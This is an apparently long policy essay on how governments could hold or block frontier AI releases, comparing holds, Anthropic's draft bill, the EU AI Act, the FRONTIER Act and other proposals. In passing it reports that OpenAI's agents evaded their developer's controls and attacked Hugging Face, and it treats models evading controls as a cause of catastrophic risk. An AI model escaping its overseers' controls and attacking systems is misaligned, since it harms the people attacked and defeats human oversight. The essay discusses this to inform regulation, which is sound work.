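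Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun to draft a common scale for the severity of a jailbreak. It would score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison was right. A scale like this would have given both sides something more precise to argue about in June. But the draft sets no score at which a government should act, and a legislature shouldn't leave that choice to the companies whose models the scale would grade.

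Lawmakers must also decide what happens if the reviewers miss their deadline. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an agency with too few testers will let dangerous models through. If it counts as refusal, an official can block a model indefinitely without giving a reason or even making a decision.

American rules on drug trials are a useful precedent. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". The hold can cover the whole trial or only part of it, such as the higher doses. The agency must explain the hold in writing within 30 days, and must reply within 30 days once the company has answered every objection. The same structure would work for AI if there were enough reviewers to read every application in time, but the periods would have to be shorter because a whole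 launch may take place within 30 days.

A hold also needs an end date. Commerce's licence requirement stayed in force until the department chose to lift it, so Anthropic had to negotiate without knowing how long the shutdown would last. Officials would have a reason to finish their tests if a hold expired automatically unless they produced new evidence.

A partial restriction usually does less damage than a complete one, if the developer can enforce it. Commerce tried to restrict access by nationality, which Anthropic couldn't check, so the partial ban became a total one. Restricting access by use would have been more practical. The government could have told Anthropic to block all security work on Fable 5 while the two sides examined Amazon's report, and let customers keep using it for other work, such as writing contracts or planning lessons. OpenAI later restricted Astra in roughly this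 way.

An appeal against a hold on a release is of little use if it takes longer than the hold. The developer needs to see the evidence against its model and get a hearing within days, and the judge needs a security clearance and a technical adviser whom neither side pays. Some of the hearing would have to be secret, but the court could still publish the result, the length of the hold and the general type of danger involved.

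### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft law. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block the release or use of a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a cyberattack, a model that evades its developer's controls, or the creation or release of a biological weapon.

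Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically examine each developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. If they found an imminent risk of one of the three kinds, they would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend the model. The draft forbids any other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, release or internal use.

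Mother Jones (2026) objects that this threshold seems very high, because the government would have to allow the release of a model that looked likely to kill only a few people. It adds that the three causes leave out other harms, such as fraud. More surprisingly, the draft, as Politico describes it, names biological weapons but not chemical ones, although Anthropic's own policy treats the two together. A model that helped somebody make nerve gas could threaten hundreds of lives and still fall outside the law.

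The word "imminent" may exclude even more. Suppose a new model would help a novice make a pathogen over about eight months, and evaluators think there is a 1 in 500 chance that somebody will do this and start a pandemic. The expected number of deaths would be enormous, but a judge might reasonably say that a small chance of an attack next summer isn't an imminent danger. By the time an attack was imminent in the ordinary sense, the novice would already have the instructions.

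The power would also have been of little use after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents had evaded their developer's controls, which is one of the three causes, but nobody has shown damage close to $1 billion. Commerce would have had to argue that the next escape was likely to be far worse.

The first argument for a narrow power is the Fable order. Lutnick's department acted without publishing its reasons or needing agreement from anyone outside the administration. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have had to put Amazon's report before a judge, and Anthropic could have responded with its tests of weaker models. The judge might well have refused the request. A complete ban is also drastic, and governments have other ways to address smaller harms, including fines, lawsuits and prosecuting fraudsters.

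A single standard of proof for every kind of order is a poor design. The law could require strong proof of imminent catastrophe for a long ban, but much weaker evidence for a two-week hold or a limit on one dangerous use. That would keep most of the protection against arbitrary shutdowns while letting the government act on a newly discovered danger.

### The Commission, Hawley and Blumenthal, and the FRONTIER Act

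The European Commission already has a wider power, which it can use without showing that a catastrophe is imminent. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 93 lets it ask a developer, where "necessary and appropriate", to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores such a request risks the same fine as for breaking its other duties under these rules.

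The European Commission can begin with a "structured dialogue", and if the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. Anthropic's talks with the Commerce Department went much the same way, but European law sets out the procedure in advance. The main gap is that the AI Act doesn't generally require the Commission to approve a model before release, so its power to intervene will often be useful only once Europeans are already using the model. Developers can challenge the Commission's binding decisions in the EU's courts, but filing a case doesn't automatically suspend a decision.

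On 29 September 2025, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would make testing compulsory before release. The Department of Energy would set up a testing programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and developers above a compute threshold would have to take part. They could not deploy their models unless they complied, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025).

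Under the bill, a developer must take part in the tests to release a model but doesn't have to pass them, so it could apparently release a model despite alarming results. The department would also send Congress a yearly plan for federal oversight, which might eventually include a requirement to pass. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill gives the department no direct regulatory power but calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into an active one. The bill also provides no new money to hire testers.

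The FRONTIER Act's emergency clause would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A preliminary determination would be enough for a provisional order. PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, says provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, while final ones would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. Violating an order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation was wilful.

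| | Who decides | What they must show | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export order of June 2026 | Commerce Department | Nothing in public | Until Commerce lifts it |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | No fixed limit |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Congress, by making testing a condition of release | That the developer has not complied | Until it complies |
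| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk, in writing | About 45 days, then up to 90, renewable |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk above the harm threshold, from one of three causes | Not public |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the FRONTIER Act, argues that the bill would let the government learn a lot but act only on large events. Developers would have to report a loss of control even if it hurt nobody, but the government could issue an emergency order only if there was a danger of catastrophe. However, reports of small accidents could help officials show that a large one was coming.

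The length of a provisional order is a bigger problem than the threshold for issuing one. Both 2026 restrictions lasted less than three weeks, so a Secretary could have imposed either one under this clause without issuing a final order. The power would also belong to the office that sent the June letter.

Congress could combine the two American approaches. Commerce could hold a model for 14 days after giving the developer its written reasons. Where practical, it would have to restrict only the dangerous use. Only a judge could extend the hold, after hearing both sides within those 14 days. In the Fable case, this would have forced the department to defend its order in court by 26 June.

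### An invented timeline

Suppose a developer submits a model for testing on day 0 and plans to release it on day 30. On day 20 the testers find that it can break into a common type of industrial control system without human help. The developer thinks the testers are exaggerating. The dates and costs in this example are invented.

| | Executive Order 14409 | Hassabis's second phase | Anthropic's draft |
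|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The developer volunteers the model | The developer must submit the model | Evaluators start an assessment |
| Day 20 | Officials can ask for a delay or a limited release | The model will probably fail | Evaluators can finish early and report by day 23, or keep testing |
| Day 30 | The developer may release the model | The developer may not release it in the United States | The developer may release it unless a judge has ordered otherwise |
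| Later | A limited release lasts until day 43, if the developer agrees to one | The developer resubmits on day 35 and passes on day 65 | If the assessment ends on day 30, Commerce may not hear until day 33 |

The executive order gives officials no way to stop a developer that refuses to limit a release, though they could try another export control letter. If the developer agrees to a limited release as long as GPT-5.6's, most customers wait 13 more days.

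Hassabis's plan would stop the American release, but apparently not a release abroad or use inside the company. The 35-day delay is based on the developer taking 15 days to improve its safeguards and the second review taking another 30. A quick retest of the one problem would be much better, but Hassabis doesn't say whether a developer could ask for one. He also doesn't describe an appeal.

Anthropic's draft gives evaluators 72 hours after they finish an assessment to report a danger. Careful evaluators who keep testing until day 30, the planned release date, could therefore report it three days after the public gets the model. Congress could fix this by starting the 72 hours when evaluators first find credible evidence of a serious danger. Even if they report by day 23, Commerce has only a week to prepare its case and get a ruling before the planned release.

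If the testers are wrong, the delay hurts the developer and its customers. At $10 million a day, a 13-day limit costs $130 million and a 35-day ban costs $350 million. Some of those customers might be hospitals or power companies that wanted to use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems. If the testers are right and the developer releases the model anyway, most of the harm falls on the people whose systems are attacked, who had no part in the decision.

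Suppose an attack would cost $5 billion and a hold would prevent it. The 13-day limit is worth imposing if the chance that the testers are right is above 2.6% ($130 million divided by $5 billion). The 35-day ban needs a chance above 7%. Officials can therefore justify a short hold on much weaker evidence than a long one. But they don't pay for a needless hold or a preventable attack themselves, and they may fear blame for an attack more than complaints about a delay, which is another reason to involve a judge.

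### Foreign rivals

Critics of the June shutdown argued that it gave Chinese open-source developers valuable time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The order took a useful product away from American customers, but if Anthropic's tests were accurate, it did little to hinder attackers, because a Chinese model that could write the same exploit code was still available.

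This objection is strong against that order, but weaker against a blocking power in general. Officials could compare a model with its foreign competitors before restricting it, and restrict only the abilities those competitors lack. A two-week hold on one dangerous use would give competitors little time. A series of holds on every American release would be harder to defend, especially if foreign developers didn't face the same tests.

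The objection also has a limit. If an American model could help someone start a pandemic, a two-month lead over a Chinese developer would not make Americans any safer.

### Political misuse

Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a "supply chain risk" when the June letter arrived. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order and wrote that "every passing day proves why that was the right move", referring to the Pentagon's earlier break with the company. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. This doesn't prove that Commerce acted out of spite, and the department lifted the order once Anthropic had dealt with the bypass. But a company shouldn't have to wonder whether spite was the motive for an order like this.

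Officials have already used this power without a dedicated law, so people who fear its misuse would not remove it by opposing one. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress needs to set meaningful standards and a defined process. A statute would protect developers only if it also stopped the government from using export law to avoid those standards. Anthropic's draft has a similar provision that would bar other agencies from suspending a model.

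A judge can reject a bad request for an order but can't make Commerce treat companies equally. The department could take one developer to court and ignore the same danger in a model from a company it favors, or it could never go to court. To make this harder, the law could require Commerce to answer every evaluator's warning within a few days, either by seeking an order or by explaining in writing why it won't. A court could then compare those explanations to see whether the department had treated similar models alike. California's proposed shutdown power would let state officials act if federal officials didn't, but state officials could misuse that power too.

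### Large firms and small ones

A company with several products can survive an order that keeps one of them off the market for three weeks. Anthropic's latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion, and its older models stayed on sale throughout. A start-up with one model and a few months of cash might not survive the same order, even if it won its appeal.

Limited releases can favour large firms in another way. When the government approves a small group of early users, those users get several weeks with a better tool than their competitors. Officials will probably trust a big bank or a well-known security company more readily than a business they have never heard of. Altman's complaint about the government picking customers applies here, although OpenAI's own choice of partners could have much the same effect.

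The best response is to limit the power to the few models with dangerous test results and to hear small developers' appeals first. Officials could also publish criteria for early access and let any organisation that meets them apply. These measures would reduce large companies' advantage but not remove it, because those companies would still have more lawyers and a better chance of meeting the Secretary of Commerce.

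### Weights that are already public

The outcome of the Fable case depended on Anthropic being able to switch the model off. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the letter of 12 June would have come too late. Commerce could still have told American companies to stop hosting the model, but neither it nor the European Commission could have deleted the copies people had already downloaded.

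A blocking power is therefore useful against an open model only before the developer publishes the weights. In the invented timeline, an order on day 33 would still protect people from a hosted model, but would do very little if the developer had posted the weights on day 30.

A law could treat a missed review deadline differently for hosted and open-weight models. If the reviewers missed their deadline for a hosted model, the developer could release it, because a later order could still stop it. A developer that wanted to publish the weights of a model that had shown a dangerous ability in testing would have to wait for a decision, but could ask a judge to set a date if the agency delayed. This would put a heavier burden on open developers, but they would get a faster answer than under the informal pressure of June 2026, and nobody would have to stop the release of an open model whose tests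 found nothing alarming.
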